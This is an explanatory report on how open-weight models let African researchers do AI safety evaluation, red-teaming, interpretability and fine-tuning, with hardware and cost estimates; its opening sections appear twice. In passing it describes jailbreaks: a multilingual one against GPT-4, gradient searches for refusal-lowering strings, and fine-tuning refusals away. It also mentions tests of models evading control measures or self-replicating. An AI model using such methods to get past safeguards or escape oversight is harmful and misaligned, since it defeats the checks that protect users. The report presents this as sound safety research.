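# Open models and the building of AI safety expertise in Africa

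## What are open models, and who does AI safety work in Africa?

An open model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights anyone can download, run, inspect and modify. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that a model learns in training, and a person needs only these and a fairly small amount of code to run it. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and outsiders can use it only through the developer's service, usually for a fee. AI safety has no agreed definition, but broadly it is the effort to find out how AI systems cause or might cause harm, and to prevent it. Much of the technical work consists of experiments on models, so a researcher without access to a model cannot do most of it. Few African universities or non-profits could build a large model themselves, but open models seem to give them free access to one.

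Most of the models that safety researchers study are language models, which read and write text in tokens, pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. To produce each token, a computer does a very large number of multiplications with the model's weights. The chip best suited to this is the graphics processing unit (GPU), first designed for video games. Training a large model from scratch takes enormous amounts of this processing power, which the field calls "compute". Fine-tuning takes far less because it starts with an existing model and trains it further on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour. A model for an African language such as Hausa or Swahili may be made either way.

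Memory is the other constraint. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes. Rounding every weight to 4 bits reduces that to 4 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop can hold. This rounding, called quantisation, causes some loss of quality.

### Degrees of access

API access is the narrowest form of access that matters for research. The user sends text to a model over the internet, gets text back and pays per token. The developer pays for the hardware, but it also decides which version to offer and can withdraw it, and the user can't see the model's internals. Downloadable weights remove these limits. A researcher who has the weights can keep the same version for years, use it on sensitive data without sending that data elsewhere, and fine-tune it without asking permission. The training data and code may still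 be secret. A fully open release includes them too, so that others can check what the model was trained on and try to reproduce it. Some authors count API access as a form of "open-access AI", but in the stricter sense a model is open only if the public can download its weights.

Even then, a downloaded model may be of little use. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, which is whether a component is available, from access, which is whether anyone can actually use it. It works through the case of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that was one of the two best-scoring open models on a Stanford University leaderboard in early 2025. The model has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Nvidia's H100, a standard GPU of the time, held 80 gigabytes and cost about $25,000. Eleven could load the model, and twelve could run it on the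 longest texts it accepts, at a cost of roughly $300,000 before servers, electricity and staff. Quantised to 8 bits, the model still needed eight GPUs, costing $200,000, so hardly any university department could run it.

Researchers can get around this in three ways, each with a drawback. They can rent GPUs by the hour from a cloud company. They can use a hosting firm that runs the open model and charges by the token (about $5 per million input tokens and $16 per million output tokens for this model, according to the same source), but then they are back to API access. Or they can choose a smaller model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released an 8-billion-weight model trained to imitate one of its large ones, and it ran on a personal computer. Hardware and models have changed since then, but the same multiplication applies to whatever model is now the largest.

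Solaiman and colleagues sort the obstacles into three categories, and hardware and cost make up only one of them. Another is technical usability, meaning whether a person has the software and skill to work with a model they have downloaded. The third is utility, which includes the languages a model handles. For example, a student in Kano may have a model that runs well on a laptop but writes bad Hausa.

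### Four kinds of technical safety work

A safety evaluation is a systematic test of whether a model can do, or tends to do, something harmful. An evaluator might give a model several hundred medicine labels to translate into Swahili and count the dangerous mistakes. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) cites a finding by the United Nations' scientific panel on AI that machines had mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides.

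In red-teaming, a tester deliberately tries to make a model misbehave to find its weak points. African authors repeatedly cite the example of GPT-4, a closed model from OpenAI, which gave advice on committing terrorism when asked in Zulu. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) use this example in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* to argue that safeguards are easier to get past in languages with little training data. Testers could find this weakness by sending GPT-4 text, without access to its weights.

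Explaining the failure calls for interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, which requires access to the weights. Only OpenAI could do this for GPT-4. With an open model that had the same weakness, a researcher could record the numbers inside it as it processed the same harmful request in English and then in Zulu, and check whether those numbers represented the Zulu version as harmful at all.

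The remaining kind of work is safety fine-tuning, which tries to fix the problems that the other kinds find. To continue the example, a team could train the open model on a few thousand harmful Zulu requests, each paired with a refusal, and then repeat the red-teaming. Methods such as low-rank adaptation, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, make this possible on modest hardware. The same methods let someone else remove the refusals on a private machine that no company can monitor. Solaiman and colleagues list this among the risks of adaptation methods that need little computing power, and it is a large part of the case against releasing weights.

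### Why African researchers want the work done in Africa

In *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) give the fullest argument for doing safety work in Africa rather than relying on results that developers publish elsewhere. They argue that an evaluation establishes that a model behaved acceptably under certain conditions, but people then treat the result as if it held everywhere. It may not hold where the language, the power supply or the staff around the machine are different.

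Ireri and colleagues use health care as their main example. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million initiative to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, against the 4.45 that the World Health Organization considers necessary for universal coverage, and about 1% of the world's health data comes from African countries. Suppose a diagnostic assistant makes one bad suggestion in a hundred. A colleague may well catch it in a well-staffed hospital, but perhaps nobody will in a clinic with one nurse and a queue outside, and an evaluation done in the hospital would not reveal that risk. Ireri and colleagues support their argument with reasoning and examples, but they did not run the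 same test on a model in two settings and measure the difference, so the size of the problem is unknown.

The leading developers define a severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A loss of $200 billion would be about 6% of the United Kingdom's annual output and about 150% of Kenya's. A disaster could therefore ruin most African economies without reaching the developers' threshold for severe harm. Ireri and colleagues instead propose a threshold of 5% of a country's GDP, which would be about $6.5 billion for Kenya and about $40 million for São Tomé and Príncipe.

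They are more cautious about whether AI might fail in Africa in ways that it fails nowhere else. They consider the possible causes of misalignment, where a model's behaviour departs from what people intended. The mathematics of training is the same everywhere, and African developers use the same architectures as everyone else. Data does differ, but they treat African data as one sample from a common range of human behaviour, which overlaps with Western data in many places and differs from it in others. They conclude that Africa is "more likely to expose universal failure modes" than to produce its own, meaning that unfamiliar conditions bring out flaws already in the model.

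The step about data is the shakiest, because they assume a single underlying human distribution without showing that it exists. I doubt the conclusion depends much on this step, though, and it fits the Zulu case well, where OpenAI's safeguards had a general weakness that English prompts had not revealed.

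## What are open models, and who does AI safety work in Africa?

An open model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights anyone can download, run, inspect and modify. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that a model learns in training, and a person needs only these and a fairly small amount of code to run it. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and outsiders can use it only through the developer's service, usually for a fee. AI safety has no agreed definition, but broadly it is the effort to find out how AI systems cause or might cause harm, and to prevent it. Much of the technical work consists of experiments on models, so researchers need access to a model to do most of it. Few African universities or non-profits could build a large model themselves, but open models seem to give them models to experiment on at no charge.

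Most of the models that safety researchers study are language models, which read and write text in tokens, pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. To produce each token, a computer performs a very large number of multiplications using the model's weights, usually on a chip called a graphics processing unit, or GPU. Researchers call this processing power "compute". Training a large model from scratch takes an enormous amount of compute. Fine-tuning takes far less because it starts with an existing model and trains it further on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour. Developers can build a model for an African language, such as Hausa or Swahili, either way.

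Memory is the other constraint. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 gigabytes. Rounding every weight to 4 bits, a form of quantisation, reduces that to 4 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop can hold, but the model loses some quality.

### Degrees of access

The narrowest form of access that matters for research is API access. The user sends text to a model over the internet, gets text back and pays per token. The developer pays for the hardware, decides which version to offer and can withdraw it, and the user cannot see the model's internals. Downloadable weights remove those limits. A researcher who has the weights can keep the same version for years, use it on sensitive data without sending the data off-site, and fine-tune it without asking permission. The training data and code may still be secret. A fully open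 release includes them too, so that others can check what went into the model and try to reproduce it. Some authors count API access as part of "open-access AI", but in the stricter sense a model is open only if the public can download its weights.

Even then, people who download a model may not be able to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, which is whether a component is available, from access, which is whether people can actually use it. Its example is Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that was among the best-scoring open models on a Stanford University leaderboard in early 2025. The model has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Nvidia's H100, a standard GPU of the time, held 80 gigabytes and cost about $25,000. Eleven of them could load the model and twelve could run it on the longest texts it accepts, which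 would cost roughly $300,000 before servers, electricity and staff. Even quantised to 8 bits, the model needed eight GPUs costing $200,000, so very few university departments could run it.

Researchers can get around this in three ways, each with a drawback. They can rent GPUs by the hour from a cloud company. They can pay a hosting firm to run the open model (about $5 per million input tokens and $16 per million output tokens for this model, by the same paper's figures), but then they have only API access. Or they can use a smaller model, such as the 8-billion-weight one released by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, which imitates one of its large models and runs on a personal computer. Hardware and models have moved on since, but the same multiplication applies to whatever model is now the largest.

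Solaiman and colleagues also consider technical usability, meaning whether a person has the software and skill to work with a downloaded model, and utility, which includes the languages the model handles. For example, a student in Kano may be able to run a model on a laptop but find that it writes poor Hausa.

### Four kinds of technical safety work

A safety evaluation is a systematic test of whether a model can do, or tends to do, something harmful. An evaluator might give a model several hundred medicine labels to translate into Swahili and count the dangerous mistakes. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, cites a finding by an international scientific panel on AI that machines had mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides.

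In red-teaming, a tester tries to make a model misbehave to find its weak points. GPT-4, a closed model from OpenAI, gave advice on committing terrorism when asked in Zulu. In *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) use this case to argue that safeguards are easier to get past in languages with little training data. Finding this weakness required only sending text to GPT-4, not access to its weights.

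Explaining the failure requires interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Outsiders cannot do this with GPT-4 because they don't have its weights. If an open model had the same weakness, a researcher could give it one harmful request in both English and Zulu, record the numbers inside the model each time, and look for the point where they diverge.

Safety fine-tuning tries to fix problems found with the other methods. To continue the example, a team could train the open model on a few thousand harmful Zulu requests, each paired with a refusal, and then repeat the red-teaming. Methods such as low-rank adaptation, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, make this cheaper. The same methods let someone else train the model to stop refusing, on a private machine that no company can monitor. Solaiman and colleagues list this among the risks of cheap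 adaptation, and it is a large part of the case against releasing weights.

### Why African researchers want the work done in Africa

Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) make the fullest argument for why this work has to happen in Africa, even though a developer in California can test its model and publish the result for everyone. In *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, they argue that an evaluation establishes that a model behaved acceptably under certain conditions, but people then treat the result as if it held everywhere. It may not hold where the language, the power supply or the staff working with the model are different.

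Ireri and colleagues use health care as their main example. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million initiative to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, against the 4.45 that the World Health Organization considers necessary for universal coverage, and about 1% of the world's health data comes from African countries. If a diagnostic assistant makes one bad suggestion in a hundred, a colleague in a well-staffed hospital may well catch it, but perhaps nobody would in a busy clinic with one nurse. Testing the assistant in the hospital would not have revealed that risk. Ireri and colleagues argue from reasoning and examples. They did not run the same test on a model in two settings,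 so the size of the gap is still unknown.

Anthropic and OpenAI define the worst harms they guard against as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A loss of $200 billion would be about 6% of the United Kingdom's GDP and about 150% of Kenya's, so an economic disaster could ruin most African countries and still fall below the developers' threshold. Ireri and colleagues propose a threshold of 5% of a country's GDP instead, which would be around $6.5 billion for Kenya and about $40 million for São Tomé and Príncipe.

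They are more restrained on whether AI might fail in Africa in ways that it fails nowhere else. For misalignment, where a model pursues something other than what people intended, they consider whether any of the causes could be specific to Africa. The mathematics of training is the same everywhere, and African developers use the same architectures as everyone else. Data does differ, but they treat African data as one sample from a common human range of behaviour, overlapping with Western data in many places and departing from it in others. They conclude that Africa is "more likely to expose universal failure modes" than to produce its own, because unfamiliar conditions bring out flaws already in the model.

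The step about data is the shakiest, because they assume a single underlying human distribution without showing that it exists. Still, the Zulu case fits the conclusion well. If a test in Zulu reveals a flaw in the model itself, users everywhere gain from the repair, and developers have a reason to help pay for the test. But a tester in London with a good translator could have found the same flaw. It is harder to know from London what to test, such as how people in Nairobi mix English and Swahili in one sentence, or what a nurse types when the connection keeps dropping.

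Orembo, who works at the policy institute Research ICT Africa, makes a stronger case for local knowledge. She separates model risks, such as deception or help with weapons, from deployment risks, which arise when particular institutions use a system. Her examples of deployment risks include credit scoring that shuts informal workers out of finance and automated welfare with no route of appeal. A model can pass every frontier safety test and still cause this kind of harm. Open weights are also of limited use against it, because nobody can learn from a model's weights whether a rejected claimant can appeal.

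### Who does the work

African governments have done little AI safety work so far. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) drew on the Global Index on Responsible AI, a survey of 138 countries by the Global Center on AI Governance, where several of them work. Of the 41 African states surveyed, 11 (26.8%) showed concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability.

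That figure is based on loose criteria. Work by non-state groups counted, so a country could qualify even if its government had done nothing. Plans also counted. Kenya was the only state with evidence in all three of the survey's categories (government frameworks, government actions and non-state activity), and part of that evidence is a passage in its digital masterplan about what a future AI strategy should ensure. But the data stop in November 2023, and governments have written much more since then. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* lists about seventeen African countries with a national AI strategy as of April 2026, most of them adopted from 2023 onwards. Binding law is scarcer. In the 2026 edition of the index, 79.5% of the governance indicators for Africa had no legal framework behind them, according to Le360's *Africa’s AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026).

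Segun and colleagues also found that no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute, the kind of body that Britain, Japan and others set up from 2023 to test the most capable models. Kenya comes closest diplomatically, since it joined the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) at the launch. It could join without an institute because the network also accepted "government mandated offices". In May 2025, Wiaterek and colleagues still described Africa as excluded from the network's discussions, which suggests they thought Kenya's membership made little difference. The network has since replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science", and the UK AI Security Institute (2026) lists Kenya as the network's only African member.

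Kenya's communications regulator runs a sandbox, a supervised trial scheme for new AI applications. Orembo welcomed it in July 2026 but wrote that the country still needed the technical capacity to test imported frontier models. More recently, the government has been working on a safety declaration with Australia, Britain and others, with a particular focus on children, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026). It has also signed a joint declaration with Anthropic on skills, research, safety and public services, as Nyambura reports in *Kenya signs AI deal with Claude to boost public-sector skills*.

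Eswatini's standards authority and a partner organisation, AICE Africa, launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence in Mbabane on 27 October 2026. The centre will first modernise the standards authority's own operations, partly through an AI platform for handling certification and inspection work, and will train auditors and regulators later. The laboratory that would test AI systems against African languages and conditions is still a proposal, and any certification service will have to wait for validated methods, qualified staff and accreditation, according to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026).

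Elsewhere, the work consists mostly of policy documents and proposals. Zimbabwe's cabinet approved a charter of ethical principles in November 2026. *Zimbabwe’s Cabinet Approves National AI Charter* (Whitehead, 2026) describes it as a guide for the country's 2026–2030 strategy. South Africa's redrafted AI policy should reach its cabinet by March 2027, months later than promised, according to *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026). Segun and colleagues want one institute for the whole continent, with enough compute to evaluate frontier models. Wiaterek and colleagues suggested a regional task force under the Africa AI Council, which an alliance of 40 African states initiated in 2025. In July 2026, Orembo was still arguing for a shared institute under the African Union, saying that 54 countries cannot each staff their own.

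AI safety work falls mainly to people outside government. Segun and colleagues attribute much of the research and policy writing to experts in the diaspora, universities and civil society. The organisations include the ILINA Program (where Ireri and Abungu work), AI Safety South Africa, and a hub at the University of Cape Town that opened with Canadian and British public money (AI4D, *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security*, 2025). The circle is small, and Cecil Abungu is an author of the Segun paper, the Ireri paper and the one with Wiaterek, so the three papers' calls for African testing capacity are not three independent opinions.

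## What does a safety experiment on an open model cost?

A student can ask an open model 500 dangerous questions in six languages, five times each, for about $5 of computing. The same test costs around $400 on one of the strongest closed models, and translating the questions costs more than running the test on either model. This kind of test requires only the model's answers. Other experiments require access to the model's weights, and their cost depends mostly on how much memory the model uses.

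### Which experiments need the weights

Safety evaluations and most red-teaming need only text, so they work on closed models too. Some studies require a closed model. A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot that Kenyans use gives bad medical advice in Swahili has to test that chatbot, even if an open model would be much cheaper.

The developer limits what a paying tester can try. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model in late 2026, does not let users turn its reasoning off, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), so outsiders cannot compare its answers with and without reasoning. OpenAI has also warned that the model's stricter cyber safeguards may interfere with some security testing, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone. Only approved organisations can use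 Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model without Fable's cyber and biology safeguards, according to TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). A red-teamer who sends thousands of harmful prompts also looks a lot like a criminal, so the company may block the account.

One kind of red-teaming does use the weights. A program searches for a string of characters that makes the model less likely to refuse, calculating backwards through the network to choose which character to change next. Strings found on open models sometimes work on closed ones, so a team can look for a closed model's weak points without access to its weights.

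Interpretability research nearly always requires access to a model's weights. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers per token into another. An API returns only the final text and, at most, the probabilities of the next few tokens. To compare how a model processes a Zulu request and its English translation, researchers need to read the lists in between. Changing those lists provides a stronger test. If adding a certain pattern of numbers at one layer makes the model refuse the Zulu request, that pattern plays a causal role in refusing. Brendon Chikavanga gave a talk on steering a model by "editing a single thought" at AI Safety South Africa's *Community Update & Lightning Talks* in Cape Town. An ordinary API doesn't allow this sort of editing.

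Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so whoever does it must have access to them. Some companies will fine-tune a closed model for a customer and host it, but the customer can't inspect the fine-tuned model or move it elsewhere. OpenAI doesn't offer this service for GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Keeping the model still

Solaiman and colleagues point out that the version of a model behind an API can change without notice, unlike a downloaded copy. If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests in Hausa in March and 70% in June, a tester using an API may not know whether the model changed or the first result was a fluke.

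Companies also retire models. Anthropic says it will keep Fable 5.2 until at least 9 November 2027. A student who starts a two-year master's degree in January 2027 could lose the model before handing in the thesis, and an examiner might be unable to repeat the main experiment. With an open model, the student can publish the exact version, the prompts and the settings, and anyone with a suitable GPU can run them again. The answers may differ slightly because GPUs round numbers differently, but the refusal rate should be about the same.

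Paying a company to host an open model gives only part of this benefit. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, a September 2026 paper from a firm that sells GPU price data, reports eighteen to twenty-two hosts for each of several popular open models. The most expensive host charged between 1.8 and 5.6 times as much as the cheapest. Hosts may quantise the weights differently, so two hosts can sell slightly different models under the same name. A careful student would record the host as well as the model, and would keep a copy of the weights in case the host stops offering the model.

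### How much memory a model needs

Running a model takes more memory than its weights alone, and Solaiman and colleagues put the extra at around 20%. That gives a short rule:

memory in gigabytes = billions of weights × bytes per weight × 1.2

For three common sizes of model, at two bytes per weight (16-bit) and half a byte (4-bit), the results are:

| Weights | Precision | Weights alone | With working memory | Cheapest suitable machine |
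|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 16-bit | 4 GB | 4.8 GB | Laptop with 8 to 16 GB |
| 2 billion | 4-bit | 1 GB | 1.2 GB | Almost any laptop |
| 8 billion | 16-bit | 16 GB | 19.2 GB | Rented 24 GB GPU |
| 8 billion | 4-bit | 4 GB | 4.8 GB | Laptop with 16 GB |
| 70 billion | 16-bit | 140 GB | 168 GB | Three rented 80 GB GPUs |
| 70 billion | 4-bit | 35 GB | 42 GB | Rented 48 GB GPU |

Google's free notebook services, Colab and Kaggle, let people run code on a remote GPU through a web browser. The free GPU has usually been a T4, which has 16 GB of memory. It can run the 2-billion-weight model at 4 or 16 bits and the 8-billion-weight model at 4 bits, much faster than a laptop can. The 8-billion-weight model at 16 bits is slightly too large to fit in its memory.

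The 20% is a rule of thumb that fails for long texts. A model stores some numbers for every token it reads so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new word. Llama 3.1 8B, an older Meta model, has 32 layers and stores two sets of 8 × 128 numbers per token in each layer. At two bytes a number, that comes to about 131 kilobytes per token. A 1,000-token conversation therefore takes only 0.13 GB, but a text of 128,000 tokens takes about 17 GB, more than the weights themselves. Evaluators can ignore this extra memory when their prompts are short, but not when they want a model to read a whole clinic manual.

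Speed depends on how fast the machine can read its memory. To write one token for one user, it has to read all the weights it uses, so Sunk Cost's online calculator, *How long until local AI pays for itself?*, estimates speed by dividing the memory's speed by the bytes read per token. A laptop that reads 50 GB a second can read 4 GB of weights about twelve times a second, so it writes at most about twelve tokens a second. A GPU with faster memory writes each token sooner, and it can also answer many prompts during a single pass through the weights.

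Many newer models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b has roughly 120 billion weights but uses only 5.1 billion for each token. It still needs about 72 GB of memory at 4 bits per weight, since any of them might be needed for the next token, but it runs much faster than you would expect from its size. Novaknown's *Rented AI Is the 1960s Computer Utility, and Your Laptop Wins* (2026) reports speeds of up to 79 tokens a second on a $6,699 MacBook with 128 GB of memory.

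Quantisation makes much of this possible, but it slightly changes the model being studied. A 4-bit copy may not refuse the same requests as the 16-bit original, so a student's findings about the copy may not hold for the original. Running the same few hundred prompts through both versions on a rented GPU costs well under a dollar and shows whether the change affects the results.

### Fine-tuning on one small GPU

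Training a model takes more memory than running it, because the computer also has to store, for every weight, which way to adjust it and a record of earlier adjustments. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that fully fine-tuning the 405-billion-weight Llama model takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, or about eight bytes per weight. At that rate, fully fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight model takes 64 GB, and common settings that keep more precise records take twice as much.

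Low-rank adaptation avoids most of this. A model's weights are stored in large tables. One table might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers, and ordinary fine-tuning adjusts them all. Low-rank adaptation freezes the table and trains two thin ones, say 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together hold only 131,072 numbers, or 128 times fewer. The computer multiplies the thin tables to make a full-sized correction, then adds it to the original. This works well when the change the model needs is simple enough for the thin tables to express. That is often the case for a change in manner, such as refusing more requests, but less so for learning a language the model barely knows.

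Across a whole 8-billion-weight model, add-ons of this size total about 42 million numbers, and their training records take less than 1 GB. The frozen weights take 16 GB, so the job fits on a 24 GB card if the examples are short. Quantising the frozen weights to 4 bits, a variant called QLoRA, brings the total below 10 GB, which fits on a free notebook GPU. The student can send the finished add-on, a file of about 84 MB, to a colleague over a poor connection. Solaiman and colleagues note that such shortcuts can reduce performance somewhat.

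The computing can cost less than a dollar. Suppose a team has 3,000 harmful requests in Zulu, each paired with a refusal, and each pair is 500 tokens long. Training on the set three times means processing 4.5 million tokens. Full training takes about six operations per weight per token, or 216 quadrillion operations for this model, and low-rank training takes somewhat fewer. A 24 GB graphics card that performs 20 trillion operations a second would finish in three hours. At 22 cents an hour, the team would pay 66 cents.

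Checking the result costs more than producing it. The team has to find out whether the model now refuses harmful requests in Zulu that it never saw in training, whether it has started refusing harmless ones, and whether its Xhosa or English has changed.

### Free tools

Researchers don't have to write the software for these experiments from scratch. Inspect, a free framework from the UK AI Security Institute, divides an evaluation into a set of questions, a procedure for putting them to a model, and a scorer. The choice of model is a separate setting, so a student can debug an evaluation with a small model on a laptop and then run the same code on a closed model. ControlArena, from the same institute and the non-profit Redwood Research, tests whether safety measures still hold when a model tries to get around them. Ireri and colleagues recommend both for African work because a researcher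 can change the prompts and the environment without changing much of the other code. For example, the researcher could give an agent a task with scarce resources.

Inspect comes with no Hausa questions or clinic records. A task designed for a stable test environment may also miss the failures that appear when data runs out or the connection fails.

Free interpretability libraries such as TransformerLens and nnsight load an open model and let the user read or change the numbers at any layer. Google DeepMind has published Gemma Scope, a set of trained tools that split the internal numbers of its small Gemma 2 models into more readable parts. Training such tools is far beyond a student's budget, so their free release matters more here than free code does.

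An experiment can need a surprising amount of storage. An 8-billion-weight model with 32 layers produces 32 lists of 4,096 numbers for each token, which take up about a quarter of a megabyte. Saving all of them for 3,000 prompts of 300 tokens would take about 236 GB. Saving them only for the last token of each prompt, where the model is about to begin its answer, takes less than 1 GB and is often enough.

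### Prices in late 2026

The two leading closed models cost the same. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than its predecessor. The price tracker ModelIndex gives the same rates for OpenAI's model (*GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed*, 2026). OpenAI charges half as much for batch requests, which return results later, and this delay is nearly always acceptable for an evaluation.

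Hosted open models are priced in a different range. One host, CloudGPU, charged $0.135 for input and $0.54 for output on gpt-oss-120b in early November, according to ModelIndex's *CloudGPU API Pricing* (2026). It charged more, $0.45 and $2.70, for Qwen3.8 27B, a smaller model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Other hosts charged less, with input for gpt-oss-120b as low as $0.01.

Rental prices for the same GPU vary widely. On 3 December, the price index *Cloud GPU Rental Live* (2026) listed the 24 GB RTX 3090 at $0.17 to $0.22 an hour and the 48 GB A6000 at $0.33 to $0.53. For the L40S, which also has about 48 GB, the cheapest offer in overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* was $0.44 in mid-November, while *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) gives the rental company Massed Compute's own list price as $0.97. The lowest offers usually come from marketplaces where strangers rent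 out their machines. These machines are suitable for public test questions but should not be used for patient records.

An 80 GB A100, a GPU from 2020, rented for about $1.35 to $1.40 an hour. Customers paid $2.74 an hour for the newer H100 in October, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A student who accepts the first advertised price may therefore overpay by more than a quarter.

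### A student's budget

Suppose a student writes 500 questions in English and has them translated into Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba, Amharic and Zulu. Models answer somewhat at random, so the student asks every question five times in each of the six languages, which makes 15,000 answers. We assume an average of 300 tokens for each question with its instructions and 600 for each answer. These averages are set somewhat high because models often split African languages into more tokens than English. The run uses 4.5 million input tokens and 9 million output tokens.

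Testing GPT-6.2 Astra or Fable 5.2 costs $396 before reasoning (4.5 × $8 for input plus 9 × $40 for output). The companies bill reasoning as output, so if the model uses as many tokens to reason as to answer, the total is $756. OpenAI's batch discount would halve that to $378. On gpt-oss-120b through CloudGPU, the same number of input and answer tokens costs $5.47, and reasoning of the same length as the answers adds less than $5.

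The student could instead rent an RTX 3090 and run a model with 8 billion weights at 16 bits. The card can read these weights almost 60 times a second, so 500 tokens a second is a cautious guess with twenty prompts in progress at once. At that speed, the run takes five hours. The student also pays for the time spent installing software and fixing mistakes, which might be another twenty hours. At $0.22 an hour, the 25 hours cost $5.50.

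A 4-bit copy of the same model might generate ten tokens a second on the student's own laptop. At that rate, nine million tokens would take 250 hours, more than ten days without a break, and use about $2.50 of electricity. A GPU from a free notebook service would be faster, but these services cut off long sessions, so the student would have to save results as they come in and restart after each cutoff.

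None of these sums includes people. If a good translation takes three minutes per question, 2,500 translations take 125 hours. Add ten hours to set up the test through an API, or twenty to run a model oneself, and suppose that everyone earns $8 an hour:

| Method | Computing | People | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Fable 5.2 by API | $396 | $1,080 | $1,476 |
| gpt-oss-120b by API | $5.47 | $1,080 | $1,085 |
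| 8-billion-weight model on a rented GPU | $5.50 | $1,160 | $1,166 |
| 8-billion-weight model on own laptop | $2.50 | $1,160 | $1,163 |

The wage and the hours are guesses, and the total will be lower for a student who speaks Hausa and works unpaid. But the ranking of the costs is unlikely to change. Translation costs more than any of the computing, and releasing a model openly does not remove that cost. Machine translation would be cheaper, but it introduces the same errors that the student may be trying to measure.

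The open models save roughly $300 to $400 on a single run. A student who runs the test ten times while improving the questions would save about $4,000, because translation is a one-off cost but the API charges for every run. This makes open models most useful while a beginner is still making mistakes.

### Sending only the hard cases to an expensive model

Researchers also have to mark 15,000 answers, and they commonly use another model to do it. For each answer, this model reads the question, the answer and 300 tokens of instructions, then writes a 200-token judgement. Marking the whole set takes 18 million input tokens and 3 million output tokens. This would cost $264 with a leading closed model and $4.05 with gpt-oss-120b through CloudGPU.

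Ireri and colleagues suggest using the two models in tiers. The cheap model marks every answer, and the expensive one marks only those that are difficult for the cheap one. If 15% of the answers go to the expensive model, the bill is $4.05 plus 15% of $264, or about $44, a saving of 83%. If 40% go to it, the bill is about $110. Because the first tier is so cheap, the pipeline saves money unless nearly all the answers go to the expensive model.

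The cheap model may fail to flag hard cases. For example, it may misread a Yoruba answer but mark it with complete confidence, so the answer never reaches the better model. Mistakes would also be more common in the languages the cheap model handles worst, and the student could report a difference between languages that comes from the marking.

A fluent speaker can check for this by rereading 100 randomly chosen answers that the cheap model marked without help. If the speaker finds no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 3%. (By the rule of three, when n cases contain no errors, the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by n.) Checking 100 answers in each of six languages, at two minutes each, takes 20 hours and costs $160 at the same wage. Tiered marking with these checks therefore costs about $204, most of it for people, compared with $264 for an expensive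 model whose marking nobody has checked.

Testing in tiers saves much more when the model under test must do long tasks. TrustList puts the cost of Fable 5.2 at $26.54 per task on the Intelligence Index, a set of tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis. At that rate, 200 tasks would cost $5,308, so it makes sense to try them on a small model first and drop those that are broken or too easy. At the Cape Town event, Jaco Du Toit spoke about cheaper substitutes for one of the most demanding tests of this kind, which checks whether an AI agent could copy itself and adapt without human help.

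### Checking the published estimate

Ireri and colleagues give the best-known cost figures for African evaluators, and one of them is wrong. They take a minimum price of $10 per million output tokens and a project of 50 million tokens, and say that it "could reach $6,000 per month". At that price, 50 million tokens cost $500. Their footnote for the token count links to Artificial Analysis's website but gives no count. Extra models, input tokens and troubleshooting can't explain the gap, because they say the $6,000 excludes all three.

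The $6,000 figure is exactly twelve times $500, so it is most likely a year's total for a project that uses 50 million tokens every month, mislabelled as a monthly one. At late-2026 prices, 50 million output tokens cost $2,000 from the two leading closed models, $1,000 at OpenAI's batch rate, and $27 for gpt-oss-120b through CloudGPU. The paper's broader complaint, that API fees act as a "safety tax" on institutions without large endowments, still holds for those who often have to test the best closed models.

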